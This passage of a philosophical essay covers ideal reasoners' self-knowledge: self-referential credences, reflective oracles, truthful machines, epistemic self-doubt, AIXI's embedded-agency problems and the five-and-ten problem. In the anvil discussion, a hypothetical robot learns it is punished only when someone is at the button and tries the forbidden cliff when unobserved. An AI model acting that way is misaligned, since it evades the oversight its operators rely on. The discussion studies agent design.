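The contradiction arises only if the reasoner is coherent, knows its own credences, and has a single number for its credence in C. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, argues that even someone badly mistaken about their own beliefs can avoid incoherence and sure losses. On this approach, the reasoner could have a credence of 0.3 in C, and so be only 30 per cent confident that its credence in C is below 1/2. This may be a good account of people, who often misjudge what they believe, but it suits an ideal reasoner less well. An ideal reasoner can't miss anything that follows mathematically from what it knows, and its credence in C follows from its prior and evidence. It could therefore be ignorant of that credence only if it didn't know its own prior or evidence.

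Other proposals replace the single credence with a set of credences. Campbell-Moore shows that a set can be stable even when no single credence is. For example, the set containing 0 and 1 is stable because a credence of 0 would make C true and so should be revised to 1, while a credence of 1 would make C false and so should be revised to 0. Revising both members therefore gives the same set. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, interprets such a set as suspended judgment, a settled attitude in its own right.

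However, one can build a new claim to defeat this solution. Let D be true exactly when every credence in the reasoner's set for D is below 1/2. If the set contains 0 and 1, D is false. A reasoner that knows this should reduce its set to 0 alone, which makes D true. Bowen answers that it should be indeterminate which set the reasoner has. But one can then build another claim about indeterminate attitudes, and Bowen accepts that this series of claims and answers never ends.

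Having no credence in C isn't a good solution either. Hájek describes an option that pays $1,000,000 if some claim is true and costs nothing if it is false. Anybody should take the option, but its expected value is undefined for a reasoner with no credence in the claim. Hartry Field's rule for questions without a determinate answer gives a claim and its negation a credence of 0 each. This is worse, because a credence of 0 in C makes C true.

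The question "Is C true?" has a definite answer once the reasoner has a definite credence, and an onlooker who knows the credence knows the answer. But the question of which single credence a coherent reasoner with full knowledge of itself would have in C has no answer. Such a reasoner can't exist, just as there can't be a village barber who shaves exactly the villagers who don't shave themselves. If we kept asking what it believes, we would be the ones who were confused. A reasoner that gives up one of the three requirements can understand exactly why it had to, and it has not misunderstood C.

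### How a bounded reasoner copes

Garrabrant and colleagues designed a bounded reasoner whose credences are prices in a market. It handles sentences like C with little trouble. For each day, there is a new sentence that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 50 cents. If the price kept falling well below 50 cents, a trader could profit by buying shares that each paid $1. If it kept rising well above 50 cents, a trader could profit by selling shares that turned out to be worthless. So the price must approach 50 cents. Traders can't exploit the small gap that remains, because their orders have to vary continuously with the price and so can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents.

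The reasoner can assign a price near 50 cents to a sentence that says its own price will be below 50 cents, because the reasoner doesn't know its own prices exactly. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proves that the reasoner becomes nearly certain that a price lies between two bounds when the price is inside them by a small margin. The margin shrinks over time but never disappears, so when a price is extremely close to 50 cents, the reasoner may not know which side of 50 cents the price is on. Garrabrant and colleagues add that the reasoner considers the sentence very unlikely given that its future price will be *exactly* 50 cents, because that price makes the sentence false. Given only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the reasoner considers the sentence about 50 per cent likely.

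In this case, a reasoner can have slightly imprecise knowledge of itself, but not exact knowledge. This is true even if it has unlimited computation.

### Reflective oracles

Reflective oracles introduce a similar blur into an otherwise ideal form of reasoning. They also address a problem with predicting other agents. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are ordinary programs with unlimited time and access to each other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, both will run forever. If both could predict correctly, whichever player was about to lose would change its choice, making the prediction wrong. A device that determines which ordinary programs halt doesn't help, because it can't in general predict a player that is also using such a device.

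*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle that can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. The programs output 0 or 1 and may toss coins. A user gives the oracle a program and a fraction *p*, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*.

- If the probability is greater than *p*, the oracle always answers yes.
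- If it is less than *p*, the oracle always answers no.
- If it is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of a yes.

Each answer is a separate random event, even when somebody repeats the question.

Now consider a contrarian program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2. The program outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. Let *q* be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*.

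| Suppose the program's probability of outputting 1 is | The oracle must then answer | The program then outputs 1 with probability | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | Yes, always | 0 | No |
| Below 1/2 | No, always | 1 | No |
| Exactly 1/2 | Yes with some chance *q* | 1 − *q* | Yes, if *q* = 1/2 |

The only consistent result is that the oracle answers yes half the time and the program outputs 1 half the time. If the threshold is 0.8 instead, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and the oracle answers yes with probability 0.2.

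A reasoner with access to the oracle can forecast the contrarian correctly. If it asks whether the contrarian's probability is greater than 0.49, the oracle will definitely answer yes, and for 0.51 it will definitely answer no. By narrowing the range, the reasoner can get as close to 1/2 as it likes. It still can't predict a particular output, because the answer the contrarian receives is random each time, but this is ordinary uncertainty, like not knowing how a fair coin will land.

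Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists for all programs at once. Any set of answers gives every program some probability of outputting 1, and these probabilities restrict what the answers may be. The theorem guarantees that at least one set of answers satisfies the restrictions it produces. The proof depends on the random answers because, with a sharp cut-off, the required answer would jump from no to yes, as the fitting credence does for Alice, and might skip the only consistent value.

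They also show that an agent can make decisions by asking the oracle which of two actions has the higher expected payoff and taking that action. When several agents choose this way, they always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each plays heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

### What the oracle gives up

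The oracle avoids the contradiction by giving no reliable answer exactly at the threshold. But a credence of exactly 1/2 makes C false, so the oracle doesn't find a credence that fits C. Instead, it models a world where no event can depend on so sharp a cut-off. If Alice's boss were a program in that world, he would have to ask the oracle whether her credence was above 1/2, and at exactly 1/2 he would get a random answer. Alice could then have a credence of 1/2 and get the promotion half the time.

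The definition also doesn't fix every answer. A copycat program asks the oracle the same question as the contrarian but outputs 1 on a yes and 0 on a no. An oracle is correct about the copycat if it always answers yes, always answers no, or answers yes half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for any Nash equilibrium of a game with finitely many players and actions, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. Predicting what will happen in a world with a reflective oracle therefore requires knowing which one it has.

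Bowen gives a human example of this kind, originally from William James. A climber stuck in the Alps can escape only by jumping a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence. Any credence he has will match the chance, so he can't use evidence about the chasm or his legs to decide which to have. Someone could argue for 0 or 1, because only those match both the chance and the outcome, or for 1 alone, because then he survives. Until he has some credence, "How likely am I to make it?" has no answer. He would be confused if he tried to discover the answer before making up his mind, but he can also see that his confidence is partly up to him.

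A reflective oracle isn't an ordinary computer program, but some are limit-computable, meaning that a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses these oracles to construct players that approach a Nash equilibrium even in a game whose rules they don't know at the start. Researchers have also used reflective oracles to build versions of AIXI that can model other agents like themselves.

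Oesterheld and colleagues describe an offer that creates the same difficulty for choices. An agent can take a sure 1/2, or an option that pays 1 if the agent's program takes the sure 1/2 in this situation, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent is deterministic and knows every mathematical truth, including what its program will do. If it knows it will take the sure 1/2, the other option is worth 1, so it should take that instead. If it knows it will take the other option, that option is worth 0, so it should take the sure 1/2. No such agent can both know its choice and choose what it knows to be best. Their bounded agents, which learn by testing, get 0 whenever they try the other option, so they learn to take the sure 1/2.

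### Machines that know only truths

A machine's knowledge of itself is similarly limited, even if the machine can think forever and never states a falsehood. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, imagines a machine that sits in an empty room and does nothing but list what it knows. It knows every logical tautology. If it knows A and that A implies B, it also knows B. Everything it knows is true, and some computer program lists all of it.

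Alexander's argument uses what we can call grounded programs. A program is grounded if everything it prints is a grounded program. A program that prints nothing is grounded, so a program that prints only that one is grounded, and so on. Each grounded program has a rank, which is the smallest rank greater than those of all the programs it prints. The program that prints nothing has rank 0, and one that prints only that program has rank 1. A program that runs forever, printing one program of each finite rank, has the first infinite rank, written ω, and there are larger ranks beyond it. No grounded program can print itself, because its rank would have to be greater than itself.

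Now suppose that a machine of this kind knew its own code and also knew that everything it knows is true. It could then reason as follows:

1. It writes a program Q that runs the machine's own code and prints every program that the machine ever lists as grounded.
2. Since it knows that its statements are true, it knows that everything Q prints is grounded.
3. It concludes that Q is grounded, and adds this to its list.
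4. Q therefore prints Q, which no grounded program can do.

So a machine that knows only truths can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness. Like Putnam's argument, this one uses a method's own workings to construct something the method can't handle.

A machine can know either its own code or its own truthfulness without knowing the other. William Reinhardt conjectured that a truthful machine could know that it is truthful and that *some* program produces its knowledge, without knowing which program. Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. In 2014, Alexander constructed a machine that knows its exact code and knows only true things, but doesn't know that everything it knows is true.

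Alexander also measures a machine by the ranks of the programs it knows to be grounded. If one machine knows a second machine's code and knows that the second is truthful, it can write the program Q for the second machine, and Alexander proves that the first must score higher on this measure than the second. Two machines therefore can't both know these things about each other.

Unlimited computation doesn't remove this limit, since the machine already has unlimited time. Giving it an uncomputable device wouldn't help either, because the same argument applies to programs that can use the device. The machine can't know the answers to both "Which program am I?" and "Is everything I know true?" But it isn't confused, because it can fully understand both questions, and both have answers, which somebody else may know.

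### Evidence of one's own flaws

A truthful machine that can't prove its own truthfulness might doubt itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* explains that self-doubt seems paradoxical because a person has to use their own judgment to doubt it.

In *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, Christensen (2007) describes a logician who has proved a complicated theorem, T, and checked the proof several times. A trusted colleague then reports that the man the logician just had coffee with has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug makes 99 per cent of people prone to errors in reasoning, and the only effect they notice is sweaty palms, which the logician has.

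Let M be the claim that T is false and that the logician believes T because of a mistake in reasoning. The colleague's warning seems a good reason to give M some credence. M implies that T is false, so the logician's credence in T must be below 1. But if T is a theorem, coherence requires a credence of exactly 1 in T, whatever the evidence. Christensen argues that ignoring the warning would be irrational even if the logician is among the 1 per cent whose proofs are sound.

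Most people would accept this about a human logician. Christensen argues that it also applies to a flawless reasoner, because being flawless is not the same as having proof of being flawless. A perfect record up to now doesn't rule out a mistake a moment ago, and feeling clear-headed is weak evidence, since some impairments leave people feeling that way. Christensen concludes that three standards conflict for any reasoner with limited evidence:

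- its credences should obey the laws of logic and probability;
- its beliefs about matters of fact, including its own reliability, should fit its evidence;
- its confidence in a conclusion should reflect how reliable it thinks its reasoning is.

A reasoner that satisfies the first two can't satisfy the third.

### The reply that ideal reasoners trust themselves

The main reply comes from Jordan Howard Sobel (1987), who held that an ideal intellect is certain of its own coherence, so self-doubt is a problem only for imperfect thinkers. Sobel saw this certainty as part of being a fully integrated mind. He also pointed out that a coherent reasoner without it will lose money, because it will accept a bet that costs it a small sum if it is coherent and pays a large one if it isn't.

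Christensen answers that the guaranteed losses that usually show incoherence follow logically from the terms of the bets, whereas this one requires the bookmaker to know that the reasoner is coherent. Losing a bet to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality. Sobel's ideal intellect would also need to be certain of a fact about itself without sufficient evidence, which violates the second standard.

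Someone could reply instead that the reasoner needs no evidence about itself, because its proof of T is also a proof that M is false. Christensen objects that it could then do the same for ten thousand theorems and conclude that it had an excellent record. That would be like checking a fuel gauge's accuracy by comparing its reading with a fuel level known only from that gauge.

For example, suppose a strict Bayesian is 99 per cent confident that the drug has affected it, and that affected reasoners are wrong about half the hard theorems they consider. It then judges ten such theorems. Because it is certain of every logical truth, it is certain that it judged all ten correctly. An affected reasoner would get all ten right with probability 1/1024, so the odds that it is affected fall from 99 to 1 to 99 to 1024. Its credence that it is affected falls to about 9 per cent, and after ten more theorems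 to less than 1 in 10,000, even though nobody has checked any of its answers.

The ideal reasoner's conclusion is correct because its logic is sound. But an affected person who was just as certain of their own mistaken theorems could reason the same way and be just as reassured.

The reasoner could doubt its proof if T were replaced with the sentence "'T' is true" and that sentence were treated as an ordinary uncertain claim, similar to how Garber treats logical ignorance. But Christensen worries that this would make the quality of the proof irrelevant. If Cherry reasons flawlessly and Kelly reaches the same conclusion through faulty reasoning, Cherry's confidence still seems more rational than Kelly's, even when they have equal grounds for self-doubt.

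Christensen thinks idealized reasoners are still useful. To study what logic requires, one can stipulate that a reasoner is certain of its own perfection, or that it has no beliefs about itself. Such a reasoner isn't ideal in every respect, because it ignores the important possibility that it is imperfect. A reasoner that only forecasts its input stream may be of this kind, since its hypotheses are about the next digits and need not be about the reasoner.

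Sobel's reply therefore works as a definition of one kind of ideal, but it doesn't show that evidence could justify such confidence. If Christensen is right, no reasoner with limited evidence can meet all three standards. An ideal reasoner that stays certain of T after hearing about Jocko isn't confused about T, which is true, or about the drug, whose effects it understands. But it has no independent way to check its own logic, and more computation would only produce more judgments that need checking.

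## A reasoner that is part of the world it models

The logician who hears about the drugged coffee has reason to doubt the proof because people think with brains, and drugs affect brains. An ideal reasoner that only forecasts its input has no such beliefs about itself. Lacking them does little harm while the reasoner only observes, but an agent that acts can damage whatever it thinks with. Hutter's AIXI is the best-known ideal agent that acts without these beliefs.

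### How AIXI chooses

AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI sends an action, and the environment answers with an observation and a reward. In AIXI's universal prior, each hypothesis is a program that takes the actions as input and prints the answers. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the rule for the action at step *k*. With w(q) for the weight of program q, it is:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) w(q)

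The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that would print this series of observations and rewards (o and r) in response to these actions. The terms in brackets add up to the total reward from step *k* to the final step *m*. Each remaining Σ averages over what the environment might send next, and each "max" picks the best action at that point. AIXI works out its best move in every future it considers possible, then makes the first of those moves.

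Bensinger (2014) describes a miniature agent of this kind in *Bridge Collapse*. Alice sends a 0 or a 1, and her environment, Everett, sends a 0 or a 1 back. She gives a credence of 1/4 to each of four hypotheses: Everett always sends 0, always sends 1, copies her, or sends the opposite. Alice wants to receive 1s. If she sends a 1 and receives a 1, only "always 1" and "copies her" remain, with a credence of 1/2 each. She is then certain that sending a 1 will bring a 1, but gives sending a 0 only a 1/2 chance of doing so, so she sends 1s forever.

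AIXI's list of possible environments includes every computable one, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so no environment on the list contains it. Time-limited versions have a similar gap, since they are computable but too big for their own lists of small programs. Demski and Garrabrant point out that when the true world is missing from an agent's list, the limit on its log loss still holds, but its credences may swing back and forth forever and its estimates of hidden quantities may be bad. The known guarantees about AIXI's *actions* all assume that the true environment is on the list.

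### The anvil

AIXI's hypotheses also all leave out the source of its actions, which each program receives as input. Under these hypotheses, the environment can affect AIXI only by sending it observations and rewards. But as Bensinger points out, a volcano harms a robot by destroying it, not by feeding unhelpful digits to its sensors.

In the standard illustration, a robot controlled by an approximation of AIXI drops an anvil on its own computer to see what will happen. Bensinger's follow-up dialogue, *The Problem with AIXI*, considers what the robot might expect. If it has always been in a laboratory, it may expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it knows something about its camera, it may think that smashing the camera will get the lens out of the way.

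In the dialogue, a fictional defender of AIXI suggests punishing the robot slightly whenever it starts to lift an anvil or walks towards a cliff. The critic replies that this would teach the robot which things its programmers consider deadly, and they may overlook some. The robot might also suspect that there is a huge reward at the bottom of the cliff and decide it is worth risking a few small punishments. It would also notice that it is punished only when somebody's hand is near the button, and try the cliff when nobody is there.

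The defender then proposes adding hypotheses in which the observations end. The critic replies that a program that reproduces the robot's past and then stops needs an extra rule. If the rule takes 20 bits, the program starts with about a millionth of the weight of one that continues, and no experience can improve those odds, because the robot has never died. Survival also lowers the weight of hypotheses that predict danger. If a hypothesis gives the robot a 1 per cent chance of dying at every step, surviving the first thousand steps reduces its weight by a factor of about 23,000 relative to a hypothesis with no such risk, even if the danger is real.

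This reply is less convincing if the robot has learned some physics. Suppose its best hypothesis is a program that simulates the laboratory and reads the observations off the camera's wires. A crushed camera sends no signal, so the program would predict blank images and no further reward without any special rule about death. The robot could then avoid anvils without knowing that the computer under the anvil chooses its actions.

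Partial damage is harder to deal with. Wyeth's *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. Suppose careful cleaning earns 1 point, smashing a pipe loses 10, and the radiation makes the robot smash a pipe on half its visits. The robot then loses 4.5 points per visit on average. But if AIXI controls the robot, its record shows that careful cleaning has always earned 1 point and smashing a pipe has always lost 10. AIXI counts the smashing as its own past choice, so it goes back in, planning to clean carefully this time, and more visits only confirm its estimates.

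According to a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed it with Hutter, Hutter expects that such problems won't matter in practice. An agent can watch itself through its own camera, as people see their own hands when they write. It would come to model all of its hardware except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions, which is the part the radiation affects. Wyeth and Hutter address this with "hardened" AIXI, which recalculates at each step what it *would* have chosen in the past. The agent then sees the pipe-smashing as something that happened after it chose careful cleaning, and it can learn to avoid the room.

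Without the patch, the robot treats the computer it could see in a mirror and the source of its choices as two things, though they are the same thing. Pierre made the same kind of mistake about London, but he could have corrected it with a map, whereas the robot has no hypothesis in which that computer is the source of its choices. This looks like conceptual confusion that no amount of evidence or computation would fix.

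However, the mistaken reasoner is the robot, which has limited computation. AIXI itself couldn't run on any computer, so AIXI is right to think that no computer in its environment is choosing its actions. Wyeth raises a more general doubt about theories of unbounded agents inside a world. If the world has limited computation, so does everything in it, and such a theory may describe nothing. One could consider what happens as computing power grows, but the answer may depend on whether the agent's power grows faster than the world's. Wyeth still thinks the project is worthwhile, because some problems, such as damage to the agent's code, don't seem to depend on how much computation the agent has.

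### Predicting actions and observations together

The obvious repair is to model the agent's actions in the same way as the answers it receives. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine an agent that does this, which they call joint AIXI. It applies a universal prior to the whole record of actions and answers, as though one program had produced both. To predict the next answer, it conditions on the record so far and the action it is considering.

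This changes how hypotheses gain weight. AIXI scores a hypothesis only by how well it predicted the answers, while joint AIXI also counts how well it predicted the actions. In the simplest case, the environment echoes each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. The table compares two hypotheses about this environment when the agent has sent and received ten 1s and is considering sending another.

| Hypothesis | Starting weight | Weight judged by answers only | Weight judged by actions and answers |
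|---|---|---|---|
| Actions are coin tosses, and the environment always echoes them | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 / 2,048 = 0.0004 |
| Actions are always 1, and the echoes stop after the tenth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Resulting probability of an eleventh echo | | 0.9 | 0.004 |

The wrong hypothesis about the environment comes to dominate the mixture because it predicted the agent's actions correctly. If the echo does arrive, that hypothesis is ruled out, but a universal mixture contains infinitely many others like it. If some program could generate the agent's actions, the mixture also contains a hypothesis that combines that program with a perfect echo, and this hypothesis eventually dominates. The mixture can therefore fail to settle only if no program can generate the sequence of actions.

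Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's predictor fails on some such sequence in the echo environment. Its probability for the next echo keeps falling below some fixed level under 1. If that level were 0.9, its probability for the whole series of echoes would be below 1 per cent after 44 such lapses, and it tends to zero as the lapses continue. AIXI's own mixture can't fail in this way because it includes the echo program, so its probability for the series never falls below that program's starting weight, whatever the actions are.

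The result depends on the programs that get stuck, which make the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. Dividing each probability by their total corrects this, so that 0.3 and 0.6 become 1/3 and 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter show that the corrected predictor learns every deterministic environment on AIXI's list, including the echo, no matter how hostile the actions are. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

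The negative result also doesn't show that joint AIXI fails. An adversary picks the actions in the proof, but joint AIXI picks its own and may never produce the bad sequence. Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case because they have no useful guarantee about what joint AIXI will do, since it isn't on its own list either. In the echo environment, an agent that settled on sending 1 every time would earn the maximum reward, and the mixture easily learns that sequence. Nobody has shown whether joint AIXI behaves well in ordinary environments.

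### Putting the agent on its own list

All these agents lack a hypothesis that describes themselves. Adding one to an agent's list of hypotheses doesn't work, because the list helps determine what the agent does, so the new hypothesis may no longer describe it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two players who each have a list of strategies the other might use. If the first player's best strategy is missing from the second player's list, adding it changes what the second player expects. That changes the second player's best strategy, which may now be missing from the first player's list. Adding that one changes the first player's best strategy again. A solution needs a pair of lists that each already include the strategy that is best for the player holding the other list.

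Reflective oracles provide such lists, because they answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* constructs a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and also the best strategies for agents with any reasonable prior over that class. Reflective AIXI chooses as AIXI does, but its hypotheses may use the oracle and can include the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. Reflective AIXI's hypotheses can cover its own actions, so there is no reason to treat those actions as hostile. It is also easier to approximate than AIXI.

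Meulemans and colleagues replace hypotheses about environments with hypotheses about "universes", each of which predicts the agent's own actions along with everything else. If the true universe is among these hypotheses, the agent comes to predict both accurately. They also construct a new kind of universal predictor that can appear in its own hypotheses, as an alternative to reflective oracles. Their agents treat their own actions as evidence, so an agent that finds itself cooperating gives more credence to universes where similar agents cooperate.

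An agent that models itself as part of the world acts differently from one that doesn't. Suppose an agent plays one round of a game against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats the copy as a separate part of its environment will defect, because defecting earns more points whatever the copy does. An agent that models itself as part of the world expects the copy to make the same choice, so it compares 3 points with 1 and cooperates.

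These constructions are the best reply to the anvil argument because they have unlimited computation and a universal prior, yet can represent themselves as parts of the world. AIXI's inability to do this therefore comes from its design, and other ideal reasoners needn't share it. Wyeth finds that with a reflective oracle, it makes surprisingly little difference whether an agent starts with one distribution over everything or with separate ones for itself and its environment. Each approach gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives. An agent that starts out thinking of itself as separate from its environment can learn that it isn't, and vice versa.

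But an agent that predicts itself may not trust itself. In an example that Wyeth discusses, an agent on an island wants to reach the next one. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put 0.6 and drowning 0. If the agent plans all its future actions, it will jump in and swim. If it plans only the next action, predicts the rest, and has a credence of 0.5 that it will swim, then jumping is worth only 0.5, so it stays where it is and never finds out that it would have swum. An agent that plans every step, however, assumes that it will control all its later actions, which is the assumption that leads the cleaning robot back into the radioactive room.

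Other researchers depart further from AIXI. In the most extreme of Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's 2012 models, the agent is just some of the digits in the environment's computation. Wyeth and Hutter think this assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence, and Demski and Garrabrant note that it still relies on a superintelligent designer who views the world from outside. In Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021), a hypothesis describes a physical world together with the outputs of programs, and a further rule determines which programs that world is running. The agent can then ask whether its own program is among them. The agent uses sets of probability distributions instead of single ones, and judges each policy by the worst case in the set. The original theory doesn't let an agent prefer that fewer programs run, so the agent couldn't want to prevent a computation that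 amounts to suffering.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that includes itself in its model of the world can know what it will do, which makes it hard to say what would happen if it did something else. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that cares only about money and chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

Two programs have access to each other's code. The universe program gives the agent program whatever amount it picks. The agent program spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I pick 5, I get *x*, and if I pick 10, I get *y*". It picks 5 if it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, and 10 otherwise. One would expect it to find no such proof and pick 10.

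But consider the statement P: "If I pick 5, I get 5, and if I pick 10, I get 0." The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof. A long enough search will find it, and the agent will pick 5.
2. The universe then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't pick 10. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is also true.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true.

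Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a sufficiently strong proof system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. The agent's proof system can carry out the four steps above, so it can prove P. The agent eventually finds the proof and picks 5. Because it never picks 10, nothing that happens contradicts P.

More computation makes this agent worse. With a short search it finds nothing and picks 10, but with a long enough search it always picks 5. The design slightly favors this result, because finding a proof can only lead the agent to pick 5. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for the shortest proof of any kind and acts on it. This agent picks 10 here, because the ordinary proof is short. But making the universe program harder to predict, without changing its payoffs, lengthens the ordinary proof and hardly lengthens the spurious one, so the spurious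 proof can end up shorter.

Using probabilities instead of proofs brings a different problem. The probability of getting $10 given that an agent picks 10 is the probability that it picks 10 and gets $10, divided by the probability that it picks 10. If the agent is certain that it will pick 5, both probabilities are 0, and it has to divide 0 by 0. This especially affects an ideal Bayesian reasoner that knows its own code and inputs, since it can work out its own choice.

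A little uncertainty makes the division possible, but the answer may be useless. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path is worth 10 to a healthy agent, but a damaged agent does 100 points of harm whichever way it goes. Given that it goes right, the agent is almost certainly damaged, so it values going right at about −90 and goes left. This estimate is correct as a forecast about an agent seen on the right-hand path, but absurd as a reason for a healthy agent to go left.

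One remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It will then sometimes pick 10 and learn that doing so yields $10. But a rare, unpredictable act can have different results from a consistent policy. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, someone applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read applicants' intentions. The interviewer would reject an applicant whose policy was to steal, but couldn't foresee a random theft, which might go unpunished.

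### Credences about one's own acts

Some philosophers would avoid the problem by denying that agents should have credences about the acts they are choosing between. Wolfgang Spohn argued in the 1970s that a theory of decision should contain no such probabilities. Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, because someone already certain not to take an option no longer has it as an option, so there is nothing left to deliberate about. Another argument for this view is that if a person's credences are revealed by the bets they would accept, credences about their own acts are peculiar, because they can make the bet come out either way. For example, most people would take the $5 bill if they were offered $20 for doing so.

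Hájek argues in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that these credences are rational, and that the bets show only that betting is a poor way to measure them. People have good evidence about their own choices, such as their past choices, and it would be strange if that evidence stopped counting whenever they began to deliberate. Giving up these credences would also mean giving up others. Someone deciding whether to drive or walk to dinner, with no credence about which they will do, can't have a definite credence that their car will be in the garage at eight.

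AIXI has no credences about its own actions, as Spohn and Levi recommend. Wyeth remarks that "for AIXI, deliberation crowds out prediction." AIXI therefore avoids the division by zero, but for the same reason the cleaning robot can't learn that it will misbehave in the radioactive room. Spohn and Levi needn't accept that consequence, because their view concerns only the choice an agent is making now, and the agent can still predict its later choices. Wyeth's one-step planner compares its current options by what it expects to follow from each, and predicts its later actions as it would other events.

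Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, suggests dividing the agent itself into Emma, who has credences about everything, including what the agent will do, and Dan, who makes the decision. Emma never knows for certain what Dan will do, because he may change slightly between her last inspection and the decision. She therefore gives every option a probability above zero and can calculate the expected reward from each.

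The division doesn't guarantee good choices. Hoang describes a row of *n* boxes and a predictor who knows Emma's credences about which box Dan will pick. The predictor puts a prize in the first box to which Emma gives a probability of at most 1/*n*. With three boxes and credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the prize goes in the second box. Emma knows this, so she gives a probability of 0.7 to Dan picking the wrong box. If she came to expect Dan to follow her reasoning and pick the second box, the prize would go elsewhere. However she divides her credences, she must give a probability of at least 1 − 1/*n* to Dan picking the wrong box. AIXI avoids this result only because its environment can't respond to its credences about its own choices.

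Meulemans and colleagues require a similar safeguard, a "grain of uncertainty", which means that the agent must give every possible history a probability above zero. The agent can meet this requirement by including one universe where everything happens at random. Wyeth points out that a universal prior with a reflective oracle also has this property, so an agent that reads its own code never has to divide by zero. What happens when the probability of an action gets extremely close to zero is still an open question. The example of the agent on the left-hand path shows why this question matters.

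### Whether the question has an answer

"What would happen if I took the $10?" can mean several things. For an agent that will in fact take the $5, they give different results:

| Reading of the question | Result |
|---|---|
| Is "if I take the 10, I get 0" true in formal logic? | Yes, and so is the same statement with any other amount |
| How much do I expect, given that I take the 10 and am certain not to? | Undefined |
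| How much do I expect, given that I take the 10 and would do so only through a malfunction? | Whatever the malfunction would lead to |
| How much does the universe program pay if its input is 10? | $10 |
| How much have I received when I took the 10 in random trials? | $10 |

Someone choosing between two bills wants to know what the universe program would pay for each choice, and that question has a definite answer. The proof-searching agent instead relies on an "if" statement that is true only because the agent won't take the $10. It confuses this with an "if" statement about what taking the $10 would pay. This is conceptual confusion in the full sense, and a longer search makes it certain. An agent could avoid the mistake with very little computation by running the universe program with 10 as its input, and it would then take the $10.

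The remedy works because somebody has already divided the world into an agent and a program with a gap for the agent's choice. Demski and Garrabrant say that most of the difficulty is in making this division, and that an agent inside the world can't observe where the division lies. They consider that questions about what would have happened may have no correct answers, only ones that agents invent. They think the puzzle would still remain, since people reliably take the $10 and must be doing something to manage it.

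In the game against an exact copy, the answer depends on where the division is made. Suppose both players will cooperate, and one asks what it would get by defecting. The answer is 5 if only its own move changes, and 1 if both moves change because both players run the same program. An ideal reasoner that knows the program, the rules and the physics of both machines can calculate both figures, but those facts don't determine which one answers the question. In that sense the question is ill-defined until somebody specifies what to hold fixed.

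The player still has to act on one of the two figures. Causal decision theorists hold the copy's move fixed, since nothing the player does now can affect it. Evidential decision theorists let it vary, since the player's choice is excellent evidence of the copy's. Each side thinks the other's rule is a mistake. If either side is right, all that was missing was agreement on the theory. If neither is, an ideal reasoner has to adopt a rule without being able to discover which is correct, as it does when its goal doesn't specify whether carbon-14 counts as diamond.

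## Which observer am I?

Self-location is the question of which observer, or which moment of an observer's life, one is. Suppose a player faces an exact copy of itself. One runs on a machine in Oslo, the other on a machine in Lima, and both machines receive the same input. The player can know everything about both machines and still not know which one it is running on, because a complete description of the world doesn't specify which machine is its own.

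The reasoner knows what the world contains but not which machine it is. In 1979 David Lewis proposed treating beliefs of this kind as credences in "centred" worlds, each a possible world together with a particular individual and time. The Oslo machine now and the Lima machine now are two centres in the same world. The reasoner can have a credence of 1/2 in each, and would find out which is right by looking through a camera. This seems to be ordinary uncertainty over a longer list of possibilities.

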